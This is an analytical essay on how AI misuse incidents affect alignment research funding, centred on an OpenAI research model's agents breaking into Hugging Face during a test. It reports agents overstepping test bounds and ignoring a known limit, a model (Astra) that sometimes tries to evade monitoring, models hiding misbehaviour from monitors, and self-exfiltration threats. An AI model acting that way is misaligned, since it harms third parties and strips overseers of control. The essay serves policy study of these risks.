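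But Woodward's reading also has support. When OpenAI repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT customers, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems. OpenAI therefore already had measures that might have prevented the incident but had not applied them. The research model was also a prototype, so its behaviour is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's alignment methods work on finished products.

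The harm probably required both failures, because better containment could have prevented it even if the model tried to cheat, and a better-aligned model could have stayed within bounds even in a poorly isolated test environment. But which failure people emphasise could affect funding. Those who agree with Woodward will want stronger isolation for tests, which security engineers already know how to build. Those who agree with Hobbhahn will also want research into why the model ignored a limit it had recognised.

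### What OpenAI promised, and what it cost

OpenAI adopted both readings. It announced work on security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, which falls into the four bins as follows.

| Remedy | Examples | Bin | Published budget or staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security | Stronger isolation of test systems, less internet access, automated searches for weaknesses | General cyber defence | None |
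| Protection of model files | Tighter control over who can use them | Developers' safeguards | None |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Software that reads models' reasoning and actions and alerts staff | Shared work | About 20% of the computing it monitors |
| Alignment training and auditing | Rewards for stopping when a task is broken, searches for new kinds of misbehaviour | Alignment research | None |
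| Incident response | Rules on when to raise an alarm and who can stop a test | Shared work | None |

The network security work fits its category imperfectly. The company is buying the same protections that a bank or power company would buy against hackers, but the main threat here is its own models. Some of the alignment work is also closer to routine practice than to research, because it applies existing techniques to more training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the methods were in development well before the incident. The new exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions are a more direct response to the incident.

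The 20% figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about another $20 million. OpenAI has not published how much computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring covers tool-using training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is probably a large amount of computing, and unlike a one-off grant, the cost will rise as OpenAI trains and tests more.

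OpenAI gave no staff numbers. It "redirected staff" to security, safety and alignment, so at least some of the effort came from other work and fails the test for new money. It was also losing safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the head of safety systems and a former head of mission alignment among several recent departures. More people may still have been working on safety in September than in June, but the published information is not enough to confirm it.

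OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune reports a rough outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The delays may have cost much more. They gave staff time to repair the systems, but a company can pause training without spending more on alignment research.

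OpenAI had another reason for these measures besides the break-in. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have critical hacking abilities, and its policy required stronger safeguards for such a model. The company told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 26 August, it described them as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra. The later account is more plausible, since several of the changes address problems that investigators had found in the Hugging Face case. But Astra would probably have led to some of the same spending on monitoring and isolation even if the agents had never left the test.

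### Requests for cyber defence

Although a misaligned model had attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 25 July that he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). He also wanted OpenAI to release the agents' records so that researchers could study them. The records could help alignment researchers considerably and would cost OpenAI much less than the computing, though publishing them might also reveal ways to attack other systems. Two days later, OpenAI had agreed to neither request (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

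NVIDIA launched a new security alliance six days after OpenAI's disclosure, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, Cawley (2026) asked whether it was a response to the incident. The timing suggests a connection, but six days is very little time to assemble an alliance, so the break-in may have influenced the announcement more than the plan to form the alliance.

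The largest commitment after the incident was OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence, announced on 3 September, six weeks after its disclosure. OpenAI planned to start with American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits. The Straits Times mentions the Hugging Face break-in as background, but OpenAI's stated reason was that AI-enabled attacks would soon become more common and sophisticated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026), the money extends Daybreak, a programme OpenAI launched in May. So the incident did not create the programme, though it may have made OpenAI keener to expand it.

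On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, which it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. That is a misalignment problem, but OpenAI did not announce a comparable sum for alignment research with the release. The announcements may exaggerate the difference in actual effort, because companies have more reason to advertise help for the public than to publish their research budgets.

### Requests for alignment research

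The clearest call for alignment money came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* asks Congress to fund "assurance science", research that makes AI systems reliable, including work on alignment, understanding models' inner workings and resistance to attack. Aaron Dorshow, who wrote it, argues that companies will underinvest because they are racing each other and the research is hard. Engineers could not trace the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to a faulty line of code and correct it, as they would in an ordinary program. He cites federal medical research as a precedent because it increased innovation without crowding out private investment.

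The incident supports only part of this argument. Developers did not intend the model's behaviour and could not predict it in detail. But OpenAI also missed several warnings and did not use safeguards it already had, and a federal research programme would not have changed that. The case for basic research rests more on later models, which may be able to get around safeguards that work today.

ARI recommends passing the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced on 3 December 2025. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions for making AI decisions easier to understand and for protecting AI systems from malicious manipulation. The senators' announcement, on Capitol Releases, puts the cost at $10 million over five years, or $2 million a year for both subjects. Only the first subject is clearly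 alignment research. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

The senators introduced their bill seven months before the break-in and three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. So ARI was using a new incident to promote an existing proposal, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The timing also gives some reason to doubt that attacks lead only to misuse defences, because Hassan had taken an interest in the espionage campaign and her bill included research that would be useful even without hackers. But three weeks is a short time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor, so she may have been preparing it already.

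Government money explicitly for alignment is hard to connect to the incident. ARI cites AI Forge as a sign that the Trump administration understands the need for such research, but the programme began before the break-in. Britain's October package fits the timing better, but the government did not explicitly set any of it aside for alignment research.

Other responses to the incident required less money. The Decoder reports that the evaluation group METR, two of whose staff took part in the independent investigation, called for outside investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to keep its documents. Investigations like these can make companies spend more on safety, but that spending will appear in their own accounts, not in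 a government budget.

### The two cases on the five tests

| Test | 2025 espionage campaign | 2026 Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Anthropic changed its safeguards at once; Britain announced cyber money five months later | OpenAI announced new safeguards within a month and $1 billion for cyber defence after six weeks |
| Stated reason | Anthropic cited the campaign; Britain cited AI-enabled attacks in general | OpenAI cited the incident and Astra for its safeguards, and future attacks for the $1 billion |
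| New money | Unknown at Anthropic, unclear in Britain | OpenAI moved staff and used more computing for monitoring, but published no total |
| Recipient | Misuse defences | Misuse defences, shared work and alignment research |
| Persistence | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

The clearest difference is in where the companies directed their effort. Anthropic responded to the spies only with defences against misuse, whereas OpenAI responded to its own agents partly by changing how it trains and audits models. One would expect this if people look for remedies close to whatever they blame. The difference was much smaller outside the companies. The break-in led ARI to ask for alignment money, but the biggest sums anyone named after it, $1 billion and $100 million, were for cyber defence.

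This may be because the accident was itself a cyberattack. Hugging Face had to repair its servers regardless of why the agents broke in, and other companies could imagine hackers using the same methods. A model that secretly falsified research results without breaking into anything would better test whether misalignment alone attracts money, because firewalls would not help against it.

The two cases differ in more than the presence of an attacker. Anthropic was reporting on customers who had misused its product, while OpenAI's own staff had started the test that went wrong. OpenAI therefore had more to answer for and could not resolve the matter by banning an account. Hugging Face was a named victim whose chief executive could make demands in public, while the spies' victims were anonymous. The models of July 2026 were also much more capable than those of September 2025. Any of these differences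 could explain why OpenAI did more, and we can't separate their effects with only one case of each kind.

Anthropic allows a slightly better comparison because it has faced both problems. It responded to harmful users by improving its defences against them. Some of its own models also gained access to real systems during tests, and it responded by building a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune. The difference is therefore less likely to come only from the two companies' habits. But the cases are nearly a year apart, Anthropic did not publish the cost of either response, and monitoring belongs in the shared bin, not with alignment research.

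The overlap in time makes it especially hard to attribute government and philanthropic money to one incident, since a funding decision in October could be a late response to the espionage campaign or a quick one to the break-in. The break-in may also have received more attention because people were already worried about AI agents after earlier attacks.

By early December 2026, governments had had almost 13 months to respond to the espionage campaign but only about four and a half to respond to the Hugging Face break-in. Companies can also redirect staff much faster than Congress can pass a budget. A comparison made now will therefore give too much weight to developers' own measures in the Hugging Face case and could miss public research money that arrives later.

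## Do misuse incidents draw money from alignment research or bring it along?

Companies seem to focus on whatever they blame for an incident, but that does not establish whether spending more on defence against hackers reduces alignment budgets, increases them or leaves them unchanged. Some critics think the budgets matter less than the lesson people draw from an incident, because fear of misuse can make a race to build powerful AI look responsible.

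### Diversion

Misuse incidents could draw money from alignment research, because an attack by people suggests that bad users are the problem, and officials fund problems they recognise. Shah and colleagues don't discuss budgets, but their work gives this worry some technical support. They sort AI risks partly by who has the bad intent, because harmful people and harmful AI systems require considerably different remedies. A minister who has just learned that spies used Claude will probably choose remedies for harmful people. Even if nobody decided against alignment research, it would then miss out on money it might have won.

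In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes a new focus on cyberattacks, crime and weapons, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar shift in Washington. Both governments had moved toward security before anyone disclosed an AI-orchestrated attack, so real attacks would probably push them further.

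But the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project less than six months after the change, so its new name is a poor guide to what it funds. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI invites work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems" and on how to design systems that do not even attempt actions that threaten collective security. This is alignment research framed in security terms. Researchers may be able to keep their funding by describing a misaligned model as a security threat, which is reasonably accurate.

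### Spillover

Misuse incidents could bring money to alignment research because much of the work that prevents misuse also helps protect people from a misaligned model. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and limits on access in their plans for both misuse and misalignment. To detect misuse, a developer can check a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, for signs that someone is seeking dangerous help. Researchers hope to use similar methods to detect a model that is deceiving its overseers. Alarm about an attack could also raise every safety budget, since few legislators distinguish misuse from misalignment as carefully as researchers do.

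However, the shared vocabulary makes the overlap look larger than it is. In the plan against misuse, limiting access means letting only vetted people use a dangerous model. In the plan against misalignment, it means limiting which files, tools and networks the model itself can reach. A company could vet its customers perfectly and still give a misaligned model unrestricted access to its servers, so the defences are worth checking individually.

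### Which defences work against both?

| Defence | Against a harmful user | Against a misaligned model that no harmful user is directing |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Cut off a known offender | No effect |
| Vetting users | Keeps dangerous abilities from strangers | No effect |
| Classifiers that judge what a user wants | Block harmful requests | No effect if nobody has requested harm |
| Patching | Closes the holes attackers use | Limits the damage if the model breaks into computers, and otherwise has no effect |
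| Training a model to refuse | Blocks many harmful requests | Uncertain, since the lesson may not carry over to what the model does unasked |
| Filters on the activity itself | Stop an attack whoever began it | Help, if the developer leaves them on |
| Security for model files | Stops thieves | Helps stop a model from getting a copy of itself out |
| Monitoring actions and reasoning | Reveals suspicious use | Helps, and is one of the main defences |
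| Removing a dangerous ability | Leaves nothing to misuse | Helps, but nobody has a reliable method |

OpenAI could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in by banning an account or vetting people, because those defences depend on finding a bad person. The break-in came from an untrustworthy model that OpenAI's own trustworthy staff were testing.

Patching is a less clear case. It does not change the model, but a patched server is harder for an AI agent to break into, regardless of who sent the agent, so better patching would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026. General cyber defence can therefore limit one kind of harm from misalignment without contributing to alignment research.

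A classifier that looks for criminal intent in a conversation has nothing to detect when an agent acts unasked, but one that filters the activity itself can still work. In a commentary on the Hugging Face incident, Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. OpenAI had built these filters for its products, but they might well have hindered its own agents too. Such filters would spoil a test of hacking ability, so they are likely to be missing during some of the most dangerous experiments.

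Monitoring is the best example of a defence against both misuse and misalignment, although developers have to use it differently for each. Shah and colleagues warn against training a model on a monitor's output, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A developer that built its monitor only to catch criminals might overlook this. Security for model files can also serve both purposes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model recruiting a malicious person to help steal its own files, in which case the same security measures would have to stop both of them.

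The defences that help against both misuse and misalignment mostly limit the harm a model can do, without changing what it tries to do. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using better oversight, and the second is to limit the harm if that training fails. Money spent on preventing misuse mainly helps the second. A funder worried about hackers has little reason to pay for research into how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves.

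Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment work may help people who want to misuse a model. They note that the inventors of constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's feedback replaces some human feedback, acknowledged that it also made harmful systems easier to train. The risk depends on how much access people have to the model. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires more access. Usually only the developer can edit its internal representations, unless the developer has released the model's files or someone has stolen them.

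Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less danger in research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A robust model would be harder to trick and less likely to drift from its intended goals in a new setting, so robustness research is one of the better candidates for a grant meant to address both misuse and misalignment. But developers would still have to choose the goals well, because a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

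### Separate purses

Diversion and spillover both assume that spending on cyber defence is connected to spending on alignment research, but the connection may be very weak. Cyber spending would displace an alignment grant only if somebody were choosing between them. The UK Government announced £90 million of cyber funding in April 2026 to strengthen the defences of smaller businesses. Coefficient Giving provides most of the disclosed money for alignment research, and neither controls the other's budget.

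This probably describes national cyber budgets and private philanthropy well. It fits the AI Security Institute less well, because it works on both problems and must decide how to divide its staff. OpenAI and its foundation also fund both. Even funders with entirely separate budgets may compete for the same people, since an engineer who can build a monitor for misaligned models could probably earn more by building one to catch hackers. Biodefence attracted microbiologists in much the same way after 2001.

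Separate purses would also prevent spillover. If a cyber budget has no connection with alignment grants, increasing it cannot bring more of them.

### Fear of misuse as a reason to race

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and ask for permission to build a better AI for defence as fast as possible. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could add that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

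A company that worries mainly about misuse, and trusts itself more than its rivals, has a good reason to respond to misuse incidents by speeding up to get ahead of them. If misalignment is the greater danger, however, getting ahead may not help, because the winner would also be unable to control what it had built. Misuse incidents could therefore increase the danger from misalignment, even if they increased alignment budgets, if companies sped up by more than the extra research could offset.

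The supplement uses COVID-19 as a precedent. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more lethal. Scientists never ruled out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic. According to the supplement, gain-of-function research was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The comparison is imperfect, because people still dispute where COVID-19 came from, whereas the use of Claude in the espionage campaign is fairly well established, but it shows that a suspected cause of a disaster can remain mostly unrestricted afterward.

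The response to the espionage campaign included a mild version of this effect. Graham used the case to argue for keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China, and Anthropic used it to explain why defenders need capable models. Neither was arguing for slower development in the United States, but this doesn't show that the campaign made any company speed up.

Fear of misuse can also justify caution. Someone who worries about criminals should want developers to test models before release, protect the model files and restrict who can use the most dangerous models. All of these take time, and some would also help if a model were misaligned. The supplement itself suggests a better outcome is possible, in which politicians who were prepared could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used September 11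 to do so.

### Does safety effort follow warning signs?

A 2026 argument addressed to AI safety donors is that safety effort works like a thermostat. When companies, governments and the public see warning signs, they worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the warning signs, so worry and effort both decline. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate for the dangers people can see. This may be far below what is needed, because a model that successfully hides its aims gives no visible warning.

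Companies have a commercial incentive too. Safety work protects their reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation, so they have reason to spend on it until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. A donor who pays for work that a company would have funded anyway mostly saves the company money. On this argument, donors should avoid research that mainly stops current models from embarrassing their developers, and should prefer ambitious alignment research for later systems, political advocacy, and ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty.

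How much a donor's contribution raises total safety effort depends on how strongly others respond to warning signs. Suppose each unit of safety effort removes one unit of warning signs, and everyone except the donor adds *b* units of effort for each unit of warning signs that remains. Let *H* be the level of warning signs with no safety effort, *D* the donor's contribution and *E* total effort. Then *E* = *b*(*H* − *E*) + *D*, so *E* = (*bH* + *D*) / (1 + *b*), and each extra unit from the donor raises total effort by 1 / (1 + *b*).

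If *b* is 1, half of the donor's contribution adds to the total, and if *b* is 4, only a fifth does. The contribution adds almost nothing only when everyone else responds very strongly. Research that leaves the visible warning signs unchanged does not trigger this response, so all the money given to it adds to the total.

Responses have varied widely. In the year after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, American lawmakers moved to cut CISA's budget, which suggests a small *b*. OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the Hugging Face break-in, but only after missing or underestimating several internal warnings in the preceding weeks. The 2026 argument allows for such delays and sudden corrections. It is less convincing for Coefficient Giving, which was already expanding its alignment funding in 2025 because models had improved, without waiting for a visible disaster.

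The argument implies that preventing visible failures might do slight harm while models are still too weak to take over, because such failures could prompt stronger action. But real incidents have victims, and nobody can be sure when models will become strong enough to take over. The argument also assumes that people will draw the right lesson. Attacks by criminals are mainly warning signs about criminals, and may lead to more misuse defences without much thought for alignment. If those defences reduced the attacks, general alarm about AI might fade, and alignment research could lose political support.

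*Notes on risk compensation* describes how a developer that can make its models safer may use the improvement to justify building more capable ones, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. In one of its mathematical examples, the added capability exactly offsets the safety gain, so extra safety work leaves risk unchanged. That result depends on the example's assumptions, but it is a reason not to treat a rise in alignment spending as an equal rise in safety.

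### A simple model of the money

The disagreement about budgets can be put into a formula. It is only an illustration, not an estimate:

change in alignment money = (*s* − *d*) × new misuse money

Here *s* (spillover) is the share of new misuse money that also serves alignment research, and *d* (diversion) is the amount of alignment money that each new pound of misuse money displaces. Alignment research gains overall if *s* is larger than *d* and loses if *d* is larger. If the two budgets are completely separate, both *s* and *d* are zero.

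| Case | New misuse money | *s* | *d* | Change in alignment money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A testing institute expands | £100m | 0.15 | 0.05 | +£10m |
| A company moves its safety staff | £100m | 0.05 | 0.20 | −£15m |

In the first case, a government gives an institute £100 million after a cyberattack. The institute spends £15 million of it on monitoring research that also helps detect misaligned models, but its busy managers drop £5 million of planned alignment grants. In the second, a company spends £100 million more on stopping hackers. Only £5 million of the work is useful for alignment, and the company moves people away from £20 million of alignment projects.

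The formula generously counts a pound of shared work as equal to a pound of dedicated alignment research, although a monitor designed to catch criminals may be much less useful for catching a deceptive model. It also leaves out any alignment grants that general alarm produces separately. Letting *d* be negative would include them, since each new pound for misuse defence would then come with additional alignment money.

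The formula gives the amount of alignment money, which can rise while alignment's share of all safety spending falls. Suppose a country spends £100 million on AI safety, £20 million of it on alignment, and an attack then brings another £100 million for misuse defences. If *s* is 0.1 and *d* is zero, alignment money rises to £30 million, but its share falls from 20% to 15%. When nothing is displaced, alignment's share falls whenever *s* is lower than the share alignment had before. Similarly, the budget for NIAID's other research grew in 2003, but biodefence funding grew far faster.

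A fall in alignment's share of safety spending does not prove that the attack diverted money from alignment. If alignment was already badly underfunded, the fall may still be a reason to criticize funders' priorities. A rise in the amount spent on alignment does not rule out diversion either, because that amount might have grown even faster without the attack.

### What the evidence says about *s* and *d*

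The British package of October 2026 gives the best public figures for estimating *s*. If the new money is the £415 million that EconoTimes lists for the four security programmes, *s* is at most 29%. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives a larger total of about £600 million, which would lower the maximum to about a fifth. The smaller total is the better basis because EconoTimes' full list comes to £621 million, and a third of that is outside the four security programmes.

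Even 29% may overstate the effect of misuse incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider concern about AI safety to security incidents that occurred while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models. If ministers expanded the institute because of those incidents, its £120 million was largely a response to models acting without an attacker. The remaining money would be for tools for finding software flaws, AI agents for cyber defence and a biosecurity programme, for which *s* is probably close to zero. In Britain, *s* could therefore exceed *d*, but that depends on how the institute spends its money and why it received it.

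In the United States, *s* and *d* have mattered less because there has been so little new public money. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence is private money, and little of it is likely to serve alignment research.

There is less evidence about *d*. No funder seems to have announced cutting alignment research to pay for misuse defences, though few would advertise such a decision. AISI gave no reason for doubting that the Alignment Project would have a second round in 2026. Using the money or staff to test for misuse instead would be displacement.

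Spending prompted by misuse incidents is more likely to displace alignment research when total research funding is shrinking, because an agency with a smaller budget usually has to take money for a new priority from an old one. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that a senior White House official said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. AI Forge, the American government's main programme for alignment research, could lose money because it depends partly on the National Science Foundation, but it could also gain if the White House counts it as AI research and protects it.

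A case with *d* above *s* is easiest to imagine inside an AI company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes safety research, capability research and customer services as competing for the same computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *d* could be high if that computing power comes from alignment experiments, but it could be zero if it comes from customer services or from training more capable models. In the latter case, alignment would benefit because monitoring also helps against misalignment.

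Rules about safety spending could also affect displacement. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Under such a quota, a company doing only the minimum could count extra misuse defences towards its third and cut alignment research by the same amount, so *d* would be close to 1. A separate minimum for alignment would prevent this, but it would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but telling safety research from capability research is harder, and some work is both. For now, outsiders cannot calculate *d* for any leading developer without detailed figures from the company.
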